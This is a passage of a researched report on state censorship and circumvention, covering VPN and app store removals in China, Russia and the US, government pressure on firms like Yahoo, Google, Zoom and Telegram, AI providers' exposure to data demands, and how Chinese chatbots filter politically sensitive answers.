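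But those customers have little reason to demand what dissidents need. Someone who uses Claude to write software loses nothing when an airport blocks foreign news, and may not mind paying through Alipay. Only 62 of the 1,667 respondents gave safety as a reason for choosing a tool, although the questionnaire did not list it as an option.

Getting started is another obstacle. Seventeen respondents pointed out that they needed a circumvention tool to find and buy one. Xue and colleagues interviewed 24 users from Russia and China for *Bridging Barriers* and found that people often learned of tools by word of mouth and knowingly accepted tools they did not trust because they needed information. People without skilled friends are less likely to hear of a good tool, and those who choose badly may expose themselves to surveillance.

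Fear may now deter more ordinary people than when Roberts, and Chen and Yang, did their research. China Digital Times (2026), in *“使用即违法”* ("Use is illegal"), reports that universities, hospitals and government offices in many parts of China have tightened their controls on circumvention since September 2026. Some have issued legal warnings or advised people to report others, and some have bought equipment that monitors users by their real names. A student who would once have used an airport for homework help now has to consider that the university might find out.

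## App store removals

A government that cannot find every proxy can also try to stop people from installing the software that connects to proxies. Outside China, most people get their phone apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play, and both companies can remove an app from their store in one country while offering it everywhere else.

### Two companies, many storefronts

Apple's App Store has separate storefronts for 175 countries and regions, and each user's account is tied to one storefront. When a government demands a removal, Apple hides the app only where that government has jurisdiction, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The government does not need filtering equipment, and the developer can still offer the app elsewhere.

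iPhone owners have few other ways to get an app. Alternative iPhone stores exist in EU countries, but Russians cannot officially install anything from outside the App Store, as Meduza's *Roskomnadzor says it isn’t blocking the App Store* (2026) explains. Estimates of the iPhone's share of Russian smartphones run from 24% to 42%, so a single notice to Apple affects tens of millions of people.

Android phones can install software from anywhere, but this helps less in China, where Google Play does not operate. Stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi and Tencent have taken its place, according to AppleCensorship's *Why an App Freedom Index?*. All three are Chinese companies and must obey the Chinese government's orders. AppleCensorship is a monitoring project of GreatFire, the group whose mirrors of banned sites drew the Great Cannon attack.

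### How an app disappears

AdGuard, which makes ad blockers and VPNs, described one removal from the developer's side in *TrustTunnel client for iOS removed from Russia’s App Store*. Such removals usually go as follows:

1. Roskomnadzor sends Apple a demand that cites Russia's law on information.
2. Apple emails the developer. Its notice to AdGuard, dated 28 April 2026, said that TrustTunnel "includes content that is illegal in Russia" and that developers must obey local law.
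3. The app vanishes from the Russian storefront and stays in the others.
4. The developer can appeal or look for another way back into the store.

Developers appealed 26,305 removals of all kinds in 2025, and Apple restored only 423 apps. Most of these cases involved fraud or illegality, so they are weak evidence about appeals against government demands. Happ, a popular program for connecting to VPN servers, did return to the Russian store in June 2026, a few days after it disappeared.

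People who already have the app can keep using it. But the software developer Tsai (2025) notes in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that they receive no updates and cannot move the app to a new phone. The lack of updates hurts VPNs most, because Russia keeps changing its blocking methods and old versions gradually stop working. Losing the ability to reinstall also matters, because people redownload apps more often than they download new ones. In an average week of 2025, App Store users made 930 million first-time downloads and 2.05 billion redownloads.

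Apple delivers push notifications to iPhones through its servers, and removing an app from a storefront does not by itself stop them. In 2018, Russia asked Apple to stop Telegram's notifications as well as remove the app. Apple left Telegram in the store but blocked its updates, according to AppleCensorship. Losing notifications makes a messaging app much less useful, but it would matter less for a chatbot, which normally answers while its user is looking at the screen.

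### Removals in China and Hong Kong

In July 2017 Apple began to remove VPN apps from its Chinese storefront because they lacked a licence the government had started to require. According to Fortune (2017), two affected companies said Apple had removed every major VPN app. Apple later admitted to US senators that it had removed more than 600, according to The Intercept (2019). The Berkman Klein Center's *Measuring Censorship On Mobile App Stores* (2019) found most major VPN apps still available in Russia but almost none in Apple's or Tencent's Chinese stores.

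In October 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, a map on which Hong Kong protesters marked the positions of police. Apple said that people had used it to ambush officers, but cited no specific local law that the app had broken. Protesters could still open the map's website and add it to their home screen, as Apple pointed out.

In 2023 Apple removed a group of Chinese chatbot apps, many of which appeared to rely on OpenAI's models. According to a notice published in part by Gizmodo, Apple told the developer of one app, OpenCat, that it was "associated with ChatGPT", which lacked the permits China requires of generative AI services. OpenAI had no official app in China, so these third-party apps were the closest substitute in the store.

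WhatsApp, Threads, Telegram and Signal disappeared from Apple's App Store in China on 19 April 2024. Apple confirmed that the government, citing national security, had ordered it to remove WhatsApp and Threads. The Great Firewall already blocked WhatsApp, but iPhone owners had been able to download it and connect through a VPN. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Apple removes WhatsApp, Threads from App Store in China on government orders* (2024), the removal of WhatsApp mainly affected new users.

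X disappeared from Apple's App Store in China on 6 December 2026, the latest app to be removed. Neither Apple nor X had given a reason two days later, according to China Digital Times' *快捷指令｜X 下架了，国区 App Store 还能下载哪些海外 App？* (2026). YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and Wikipedia remained in the store even though China's firewall blocks them, so someone who subscribed to an "airport" (a commercial proxy service) could still install YouTube.

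Many other apps never get into the Chinese store. Apple requires companies that provide internet content to supply an ICP filing number, which shows they have registered with the Chinese authorities, and China Digital Times blames this rule for the growing number of missing apps. A foreign company without a number can't list its app there, even if no official has objected to it.

### Removals in Russia

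On 17 September 2021, the first day of Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app made by the team of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The app recommended the candidate in each district with the best chance of beating the ruling party. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees.

Removals then became routine. Apple took down seven apps at Roskomnadzor's request in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). In all but eight of these cases, Roskomnadzor relied on a law written for blocking websites. The apps removed in 2024 included those of Radio Liberty and Current Time, two American-funded news outlets. Apple also removed an app by Navalny's foundation that randomly picked one of Vladimir Putin's three election opponents for the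 user to vote for.

In 2025 the total jumped to 1,213, many of them VPN apps. The removals continued in 2026:

- In March, more than two dozen VPN clients went, including Streisand, V2Box and v2RayTun.
- In April, Apple removed TrustTunnel.
- In October, it removed Incy, one of the alternatives to Happ. The notice reached Incy's developers overnight on 27 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора* (2026).

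The Incy app comes with no servers. Users add the settings of a server they run themselves or rent, much as customers of a Chinese "airport" (a seller of proxy access) paste a link into a separate app. Roskomnadzor is therefore trying to remove apps that cannot get past a block on their own. This is easier than finding the servers, because hundreds of small sellers may depend on the same few apps.

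### Pressure from a democracy

The ICEBlock app let people in the United States report sightings of immigration officers to other users nearby. Apple approved it in April 2025. On 24 September, a gunman attacked an immigration facility in Dallas, and two detainees died. Apple removed ICEBlock and similar apps on 2 and 3 October, citing information from law enforcement about "safety risks". Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said publicly that she had demanded ICEBlock's removal. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) reported that Apple again cited safety as its reason to a member of Congress in September 2026.

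That reason is harder to apply to Eyes Up, which Apple removed in the same sweep. Eyes Up was an archive of videos of immigration officers at work and did not show officers' current locations, according to Novaknown's *Apple’s ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026). ICEBlock had no website, unlike HKmap.live, and no Android version, so Tsai expected the removal to put an end to it eventually.

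American law can also require app removals. Early in 2025, a statute aimed at apps controlled by foreign adversaries barred Apple from distributing 39 apps made by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Apple restored them on 13 February after an executive order.

### Why the totals disagree

Apple reports removing 2,045 apps on government demand in 2025, about 1% of all removals that year. Russia accounted for more than half, followed by Vietnam with 335 and China with 196. In 2024, China had by far the most, with 1,307, according to Heise's *Apple's App Store transparency report*.

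These figures omit at least some removals made under informal pressure. Apple's US total for 2025 is 39, all of them ByteDance apps according to a footnote. The total therefore excludes ICEBlock and Eyes Up, even though an attorney general took credit for demanding one of those removals.

GreatFire uses a much broader measure. According to AppleCensorship, GreatFire's software checks every storefront and, if at least one offers an app, marks it as unavailable in the others where it is missing. This catches removals that neither Apple nor a government has announced, but it also includes apps that developers chose not to offer in a country.

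| | Apple's figures | GreatFire's figures |
|---|---|---|
| VPN apps removed in China, 2017 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 |
| Russia, 2024 | 171 apps of all kinds removed in the year | 98 VPN apps unavailable by September |
| China | 1,307 apps removed in 2024 | 66 of the world's 108 most downloaded apps unavailable |
| United States | 39 apps removed in 2025 | 8 of the same 108 unavailable |

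The Russian figures for 2024 may be compatible. News reports at the time said that Roskomnadzor had ordered Apple to remove 25 VPN apps. GreatFire found that nearly 60 had disappeared between 4 July and 18 September, bringing the total missing to 98. In *Unveiling the Extent of VPN App Removals by Apple* (2024), GreatFire called these silent removals. Apple's later total of 171 is large enough to include them all, but Apple does not name the apps, so outsiders cannot check this.

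Once China's filing rule keeps unregistered apps out of the store, the authorities have fewer apps to remove. The fall in removals from 1,307 to 196 is therefore not good evidence that censorship has eased.

GreatFire also tested whether sensitive apps are generally more likely to be missing from Apple's app stores. It assembled lists of 1,000 apps, including VPNs and apps for religious groups, activists and LGBTQ+ people. AppleCensorship's *AFI 2024* reports that, contrary to GreatFire's expectations, these apps were not markedly more likely to be missing in most storefronts. Political removals may therefore be concentrated in a few countries.

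### Google and installation from outside the store

Google has complied with Russia's demands much less often than Apple. Between 12 March and 1 April 2025, Roskomnadzor sent it 214 removal demands, 212 of them for VPNs and similar tools. GreatFire found only six of those 212 missing from the Russian Play store, including ExpressVPN, according to TechRadar's *Russia demands over 200 VPNs are removed from the Play Store*. www1.ru's *Apple removes dozens of blocking bypass apps from Russian App Store* (2026) noted that the VPN clients Apple removed in March 2026 were still on Google Play afterwards. This record doesn't guarantee that Google will keep such apps available, since it removed the Navalny app in 2021, when its employees were at risk.

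If Google complies with a government's demand to remove an app, Android users can still download the installation file from the developer's website or copy it from a friend's phone. They can also share the file on a memory card, even during an internet shutdown. However, they have to find updates themselves and make sure the file is genuine, because a fake VPN can be used to spy on people who are trying to avoid surveillance.

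Google has begun to limit Android users' freedom to install apps from outside its store. Under a plan it announced in August 2025, phones that it certifies will normally install an app only if the developer has registered their identity with Google. Google says the rule is for security, and it later promised experienced users a way to install unregistered apps. GreatFire objects in *Hidden Gatekeeping* that such restrictions centralise control. If a developer of circumvention tools lives under the censoring government, registration would put their name on record at a company that governments can pressure. Governments could also ask Google to block an app that was never in its store.

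iPhone owners mostly depend on a foreign account. ExpressVPN reminded its Chinese customers in 2017 that they could use another country's storefront by giving a foreign billing address, and China Digital Times still recommends a foreign account for reinstalling lost apps. This costs little, but it is one more task for people who, as Roberts found, often give up at a small inconvenience.

In June 2026 Apple removed the messenger MAX and then all of VK's other apps, citing sanctions. Xinhua's *Apple removes apps of Russian social media giant VK from App Store* (2026) reported VK's reply that it was on no sanctions list. Google removed VK's apps on 16 July, a few days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. Russia has since demanded that Apple permit alternative stores so that iPhone owners can get these apps again. In August it opened an antitrust case over Apple's alleged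 refusal to preinstall MAX and a domestic store, RuStore, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens Antitrust Case Against Apple Over App Preinstallation Rules* (2026). Opening the iPhone to other stores might help VPN developers too, but only if a store that ignored Roskomnadzor could operate on it.

### Apple's defence and the reply

Apple argues that it has to obey a country's laws to remain useful to people there. Asked about its Russian removals in late 2024, the company said that refusing could leave it unable to "operate an App Store or distribute content in the country". It added that the US government had encouraged it to keep its services available in Russia for the sake of democratic principles. The Chinese storefront gives this argument some support, since it still offers Wikipedia and the English-language apps of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, which might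 all disappear if Apple had to leave.

Critics doubt that the law requires so many removals. More than 100 foreign news publications are missing from the Chinese store, along with over a dozen apps about the Dalai Lama's teachings and more than two dozen for LGBTQ people. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, points out that many of the politically sensitive apps do not appear to be explicitly illegal in China. A coalition of human rights organisations urged Apple in a 2024 open letter to stop complying with Russian orders, according to AppleCensorship's *Apple Tightens Censorship of VPN Apps in Russia’s App Store*.

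Events in Russia have partly tested Apple's warning. Google ignored nearly all 212 demands about VPNs in 2025, and Play still operates there. Monitors measured its availability at just over 20% on 20 July 2026, but hardly any users complained. Apple defied Russia that month by missing a 15 July deadline to preinstall Russian software. Three days later the App Store became unreliable, and its measured availability fell to about 50%. Roskomnadzor denied blocking it. In a Meduza poll of nearly 24,000 readers, 3% said the store did not work for them.

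Refusal therefore seems to do real harm, but so far less than Apple feared. The Kremlin complained that the loss of VK's apps hurt tens of millions of people, and a full block of the App Store would affect the same people. China would be a harder test, because Google Play is already unavailable there and Chinese companies make phones with their own app stores.

### Which AI apps are missing

OpenAI offers its iPhone and Android apps only in the places listed in *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. The list omits China, Hong Kong, Macao, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela. OpenAI decides the list, so Apple's count of government removals does not cover the app's absence from these places. The list includes several countries with heavy censorship, among them Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. Vietnam's government obtained 335 removals in 2025, so it knows how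 to get an app taken down if it comes to object to ChatGPT.

A store can also remove an AI app everywhere at once. In November 2026 Apple withdrew Talkie, a companion chatbot with about 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). Mendes (2026) reported in *Telegram briefly pulled from the App Store over child sexual abuse material* that Telegram had briefly disappeared worldwide in August for that reason. No government is known to have ordered either removal, but users in censoring states lost the apps along with everyone else.

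Losing a chatbot's app is usually tolerable because the website does most of the same things. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) used network measurements from 74 countries between 12 and 25 April 2026 to see which AI sites people could reach. ChatGPT's site was fully blocked in one country and faced interference in 12 others. In China, every test of ChatGPT's site failed, while every test of Claude's succeeded. In Russia, between 3.8% and 8.1% of tests showed signs of interference, depending on the service.

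But these tests only check whether a site responds. Most popular foreign models block Russian IP addresses, so Russians typically need a VPN even to use the websites, as people in China do to use ChatGPT's. A VPN usually has to run as an app on the phone, and a website can't replace it. Removing Happ or Incy from the App Store can therefore cut an iPhone owner off from ChatGPT more effectively than removing the ChatGPT app would.

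## How governments make foreign companies comply

Apple removes apps in Russia and China because it fears losing its business there. Governments can also arrest a foreign company's local staff, seize its records and equipment, withdraw its licence, block its payments, or slow its service until customers leave. They can pressure a company with no staff or assets in the country if one of its executives travels there.

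### Local staff with access to user records

In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used his Yahoo email account to send a pro-democracy group overseas a government order telling journalists not to cover the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. On 24 April the Beijing State Security Bureau demanded in writing that Yahoo's Chinese subsidiary provide information about the account, citing a suspected leak of "state secrets to foreign entities". The subsidiary's Beijing office complied, and Shi received a ten-year prison sentence.

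At a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing in November 2007, Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, said that employees in China who refused government demands could go to prison, and that he couldn't ask them to "put their own freedom at risk" (*Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress*, 2008). The committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, pointed out that Yahoo had no American lawyers in Beijing and no procedure for headquarters to review the demands. This left the decision to employees whom the police could arrest.

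Callahan told Congress in 2006 that Yahoo knew nothing about the nature of the investigation. Eight months later he learned that the demand mentioned state secrets, but he did not correct his testimony. He still maintained that the phrase did not show the case was political, because China's secrecy law also covers military, economic and scientific information. Lantos replied that anyone working in China would recognise it as a charge commonly used against dissidents. This ambiguity is a good reason to have someone outside the country review such demands.

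Yahoo apologised to the families of Shi and another prisoner, and settled a lawsuit over the case a week after the hearing, as Newswatch's *Yahoo settles jailed Chinese journalist lawsuit* (2007) reported. In 2005, Yahoo had sold its Chinese business to Alibaba, a Chinese company, in exchange for about 40% of Alibaba. The sale ended Yahoo's responsibility for local staff but did not protect its former users. Lantos noted that the business would still hand a dissident's records to the police, and Yahoo had only one of four seats on Alibaba's board.

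### A slow service and a licence

Google at first had no staff or equipment in China. When China blocked its search engine in 2002, Google refused to censor its results, and access largely returned within about two weeks. The connection then became slow and unreliable. Schrage (2006), a Google vice president, told Congress in *Testimony of Google Inc* that Google.com was unreachable from China about 10% of the time and that its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, its main Chinese rival. Baidu's share of the search market rose from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's fell below 30%. Schrage blamed Google's loss of market share more on the poor connection than on Baidu's improvements.

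Most of the delay occurred at the international gateways, so Google could avoid it only by putting servers inside China. For that it needed an Internet Content Provider licence, which required the holder to filter its results. In January 2006 Google launched Google.cn, a censored search engine that told users when it had removed results. Google estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of searches, though these would include many of the searches that mattered most to dissidents.

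Google kept its email and blogging services out of China. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* reports that Google wanted to avoid the kind of demand for user records that Yahoo had received. A local employee cannot hand over records stored abroad that nobody in the local office can open.

In January 2010, after discovering that hackers had targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, Google announced that it would stop censoring Google.cn. In March it began redirecting the site's visitors to its uncensored Hong Kong site because, according to Google (2010), China had made clear that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". Digital Media Wire reported that the company stressed that its American executives had made the decision and that nobody should hold its Chinese employees responsible.

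But Google kept its sales and research staff in China and still needed the licence, which officials threatened to revoke. The day before the licence expired in June, Google said it would replace the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010). China renewed the licence in July. Google had given up very little, since users needed only one extra click and it still refused to censor its results.

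### The threat to switch off a market

Zoom, an American video-calling company, depended on China for staff as well as revenue. About a third of its developers worked there, according to Fortune (2020), and many of its business customers used it to reach colleagues and suppliers in the country. Its contact with the Chinese authorities was a local employee, Xinjiang Jin, whom American prosecutors charged in 2020. The charges are allegations, and Jin was not in US custody when prosecutors announced them, but they rest on internal emails, which rarely become public in such cases.

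In May 2018, Chinese officials asked Zoom to end the meetings of a government critic in New York, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*. Employees moved the critic's meetings to a slow server they called a "quarantine zone", hoping the critic would stop using Zoom. They also feared that China would flood Zoom with traffic, as they believed it had done to a competitor. In June, after another visit from officials, Jin, a Zoom employee, closed about 15 accounts belonging to users in the United States. Two weeks later, Zoom learned that the Chinese regulator had still issued it a formal notice about "harmful political information".

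China blocked Zoom on 8 September 2019. Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, flew to Beijing in October to meet the police. Zoom then promised in writing to monitor users' communications for mentions of the Tiananmen massacre, the Hong Kong protests, Falun Gong and the Dalai Lama. The block ended on 17 November. Zoom later said that it had not carried out parts of this plan, including software to analyse the content of meetings hosted in China, according to CyberScoop's *Zoom executives knew about key elements of plan to censor Chinese activists*.

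In May 2020, the government next told Zoom to shut down online meetings that commemorated Tiananmen. Human Rights Watch's *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020) reports that Jin warned American colleagues that China might "ban all overseas servers". Zoom's *Improving Our Policies as We Continue to Enable Global Collaboration* (2020) says the company ended three of four meetings and closed or suspended five hosts' accounts, four in the United States and one in Hong Kong.

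In *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Jin and others also gave Zoom's American staff a false reason to act by creating accounts in other people's names and submitting complaints that the meetings promoted terrorism or child abuse. Police in China detained at least one person who had planned to speak and visited another participant's family.

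Zoom restored the five accounts and promised that Chinese demands would no longer affect anyone outside mainland China. It also built a tool to remove participants from a meeting by country. The tool protects a host in New York but makes it easier to exclude people in China, because Zoom no longer has to shut down the whole meeting and face complaints from abroad.

### Offices and bank accounts in Russia

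Russia passed a law in July 2021 that requires foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily users in the country to open an office there. The penalties for refusing start with a ban on advertising, followed by a ban on payments, and end with slowing or fully blocking the service. An office also gives the state local employees it can threaten, as it did in September 2021 over the Navalny app.

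Russia used its power over payments against Google in 2022, when the authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary. The subsidiary could no longer pay its staff or suppliers and filed for bankruptcy. Google kept offering its free services, including search and YouTube, from abroad. By the time Google ignored most of Roskomnadzor's demands to remove VPN apps in 2025, the state had already taken the subsidiary's money and had few employees left to threaten, though it could still slow or block Google's services.

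### An arrest abroad

Telegram, whose head office is in Dubai, had little in France for the authorities to seize. French police instead arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and he faced charges including complicity in the spread of child sexual abuse material. Less than a month later, Durov announced that Telegram would give authorities users' IP addresses and phone numbers in response to valid legal requests, according to Fortune (2024). Its previous privacy policy had allowed this only in terrorism cases, 404 Media reported.

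| Telegram's disclosures | Before or around the change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| France, requests answered | 210 (July–September 2024) | 673 (October–December 2024) |
| United States, requests answered | 14 (January–September 2024) | About 886 (October–December 2024) |
| Worldwide, users affected | 5,826 (January–March 2024) | 22,777 (January–March 2025) |

The French figures come from The New Arab's *Surge in Telegram user data passed to French authorities*. The American figures come from 404 Media, which reported 900 answered requests for all of 2024, and the worldwide figures come from its *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. These figures cover only requests that Telegram answered, so they do not show how often it refused. Police probably also made more requests once they expected an answer. Telegram had already answered 75 requests from Brazil in the first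 quarter of 2024, months before the arrest.

Russia banned Telegram for more than two years without obtaining the keys to its users' messages. Durov's arrest apparently led the company to change its policy within weeks. The IP addresses and phone numbers it agreed to disclose reveal much less than the keys would have, but they can be enough to identify the person behind an anonymous channel. The danger to dissidents therefore depends on which governments' requests Telegram accepts as valid.

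### What the compliance figures leave out

Many technology companies publish how many government demands they receive and how many they obey. OpenAI's figures show rapid growth:

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Other account data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

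In late 2024 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 77% of requests for content and 75% of requests for other account data, such as names, email addresses and payment information. A year later the figures were 83% and 65%. Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half it received two requests for content and 20 for account data, and it provided some account data in seven of those 20 cases.

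These shares are a poor measure of how well a company protects dissidents, because an ordinary fraud case and a case like Shi Tao's each count as one request. A company that answered 1,000 requests about thieves and one about a journalist would have almost the same record as a company that refused only the request about the journalist. OpenAI and Anthropic don't break down their figures by country, so the figures don't show whether a censoring state has ever obtained anyone's prompts.

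The way a company counts requests also affects its reported compliance rate. Apple, for example, counts a request as new if an agency has to amend it with new legal papers. Suppose a company with this rule receives 100 requests, complies with 60, and rejects 40 because of paperwork errors. If the agencies correct all 40 and the company then complies, its report would show 140 requests and a compliance rate of 71%, even though every agency got what it wanted.

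The most worrying government demands may never be counted. From 2018 Zoom had a written policy that required governments to submit formal legal papers, and a team to handle them. Jin wrote in a 2019 email that Chinese police and state security preferred to contact his own team "by phone call and meetings". According to prosecutors, these demands bypassed the company's lawyers, so a report based on the official procedure would have missed them. A company that monitors its users in advance, as Zoom promised to do, may also receive fewer demands.

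Reports on user data do not cover demands to remove or restrict content. OpenAI (2025) requires governments to make such demands in writing, from an official email address and with a legal basis, and says it weighs their effect on users' human rights. European law obliges OpenAI to report how it responds to government orders, but its half-yearly reports on user data give no equivalent figures for the rest of the world. A government outside Europe could therefore ask it to stop ChatGPT from discussing a subject without the public finding out.

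### When exposure fails to predict compliance

Google's behaviour in Russia and Zoom's in China suggest that a company is more likely to comply the more it could lose in a country, but several other cases do not fit this pattern.

In 2006, Google had little business in China to lose, but it agreed to censor because it hoped to earn money there. The prospect of revenue can therefore give a government leverage before a company has opened an office. By 2010, Google had a growing business in China but refused to keep censoring, because it wanted to protect its reputation elsewhere and the hacking of its systems had made doing business in China more costly.

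Twitter had no office in Russia when Roskomnadzor slowed its service in March 2021 over posts that the agency said concerned suicide, drugs and child sexual abuse. In May the agency ended the slowdown on fixed connections, saying that Twitter had deleted 91% of these posts. Twitter's own rules already banned much of this material, so the company gave up little by deleting it. It might have resisted more if the agency had asked it to delete only posts by opposition politicians.

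Apple's behavior is harder to explain, because its app removals in Russia rose sharply after it stopped selling its products there in March 2022. The company still wanted to keep its App Store open in the country, and removing an app takes little effort. A government with only one threat left can still get a company to comply with many demands if each is easy to meet.

The prediction must therefore also account for the money and reputation a company would lose by complying, and the trouble it would face at home. Even then, a handful of famous cases cannot be used to estimate how often threats work, because companies have little reason to publicise demands they obeyed quietly. The public knows about Yahoo and Zoom because of a congressional investigation and a criminal case.

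Complying also did little to protect Zoom. China blocked the service a year after the company began closing critics' accounts, and kept making demands after it lifted the block. Zoom said in a later annual report that China had at times shut off its service without warning and asked it to move Chinese users' data from the United States to China.

### What AI providers have at stake

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, so those governments can't threaten to withdraw a licence or cut off subscriptions, and OpenAI has less reason to answer their demands. Microsoft and Amazon, two of OpenAI's cloud hosts, have more to lose. Microsoft complies with Chinese censorship law in Bing, and Amazon has provided cloud technology to local companies to maintain its presence in China, CyberScoop reports. China could in principle threaten those businesses over a model that either company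 hosts, though no such case is publicly known.

AI providers are becoming more exposed to government pressure in the Persian Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Google opened cloud data centres in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, in 2023, despite objections from human rights groups. The Emirati and Saudi governments both imprison people for what they write online.

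A data centre gives a government more leverage than an office does, because the company can't quickly move it and the police can enter it. The danger to users depends largely on what the centre does. A centre that only trains models may hold no conversations, while one that answers users' questions handles the text in readable form. If a centre stores chats, the government could demand them, much as the Beijing police demanded records from Yahoo. Local employees add to the danger, especially if they can open records stored abroad.

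Gulf governments have also invested in AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's in September 2025. A small shareholder cannot order a company to hand over a user's chats, just as Yahoo could not control Alibaba even with 40% of its shares. But a company that expects to need more money may hesitate to offend an investor. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company.

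Gulf states also depend on foreign companies. They need American AI chips, which require US export licences, and they want the prestige of hosting leading companies. Forcing a provider to betray a dissident could put both at risk if it became public, but that offers little protection against a quiet request about someone few people have heard of.

OpenAI's policy allows it to give user data to foreign governments in some cases. Most of its users outside Europe have a contract with its American company. That company may answer a foreign government directly if the order would be valid in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with American law, international human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. Otherwise the government has to go through the American authorities. OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it. Secrecy orders are common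 in security cases.

### Why prompts are more dangerous than searches

One chatbot conversation could give a prosecutor stronger evidence of intent than years of searches. Searches are mostly short phrases with many possible explanations. Someone who looks up the date of a banned demonstration may want to join it, avoid the traffic or write a school essay. Chatbot users are more likely to explain why they want help. They may paste in a leaked document, name the colleague who supplied it and ask how to send it abroad without being caught.

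Conversations can also mislead. A novelist may ask how a character would smuggle papers out of a ministry, and a frightened person may describe plans they never meant to carry out. Police who want a conviction can leave out that context.

Yahoo supplied information that helped the police find the person behind one email. A chatbot's records could also have shown earlier drafts, any doubts the user expressed about the risk, and any follow-up questions. Encrypted messaging services can avoid holding readable messages, but an ordinary hosted model has to process the user's text in readable form to answer it. Providers can still choose how long to keep conversations and where to store them. They have to make that choice before the police ask for the records, as Google did in 2006 when it kept Gmail out of China.

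## Services that stay available but change their answers

A government with power over a chatbot's provider can have the provider change the answers rather than block the service. Someone in Shanghai who asks a Chinese chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 may have a fast connection and a working account but get no answer. If the chatbot instead gives a fluent but incomplete answer, the user may not notice that anything is missing.

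### Where an answer can change

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Later training teaches the model how to behave, including what to refuse. The company that runs the chatbot then adds system instructions, which the model receives before each conversation and users normally don't see. It can also add filters, separate software that checks the question, any web search results and the answer.

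| Where the change occurs | What happens | Does it come with a downloaded copy of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model picks up a state's wording because it has seen so much of it | Yes |
| Later training | Developers teach the model to refuse or to prefer approved wording | Yes |
| System instructions | Hidden text tells the model how to treat a subject | No |
| Input filter | Software stops the question before the model answers | No |
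| Search filter | Software stops the reply after seeing what the search found | No |
| Output filter | Software withdraws the answer while the model is writing it | No |

Instructions and filters are easier to change than the model itself, and a company can apply them in one country only.

### China's rules for chatbots

China requires a chatbot to pass government testing before the public can use it. Rules on synthetic content require companies to label AI-generated material and to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing must include the company's security monitoring policies and emergency plans. Measures that followed in 2023 require generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values" and bar them from producing anything that may harm national security or that other laws forbid.

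In July 2023, Chinese authorities reportedly ordered two sites to stop offering generative AI because the sites had not met the legal requirements. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba released their first approved products to the public the next month. By 2024, China had 188 approved providers and more than 600 million users.

These rules make a company answerable for sentences it cannot fully predict. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen was asked five times why Qin Gang had lost his post as China's foreign minister. One answer called the change a normal rotation of officials, but the other four said he had been dismissed and mentioned reports of an affair. Training had led the model to give the approved version only some of the time, so companies add filters.

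### How five Chinese chatbots block answers

The Qin Gang test comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the filters in five popular chatbots. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions likely to trigger blocking, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025, a program typed every question into each chatbot's website five times, at human speed and in a new chat each time. The researchers also decrypted the traffic on their own machine to compare what the service sent with what the page displayed.

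| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Share blocked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 78% |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 37% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 26% |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6% |

All five services blocked some questions at the input stage and some answers at the output stage. Input filters were very consistent. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi stopped the same questions in all five attempts, including "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts. Output filters were erratic because they react to whatever the model writes. Services withdrew an answer at least once in 349 cases, but did so in all five attempts in only 29 of them.

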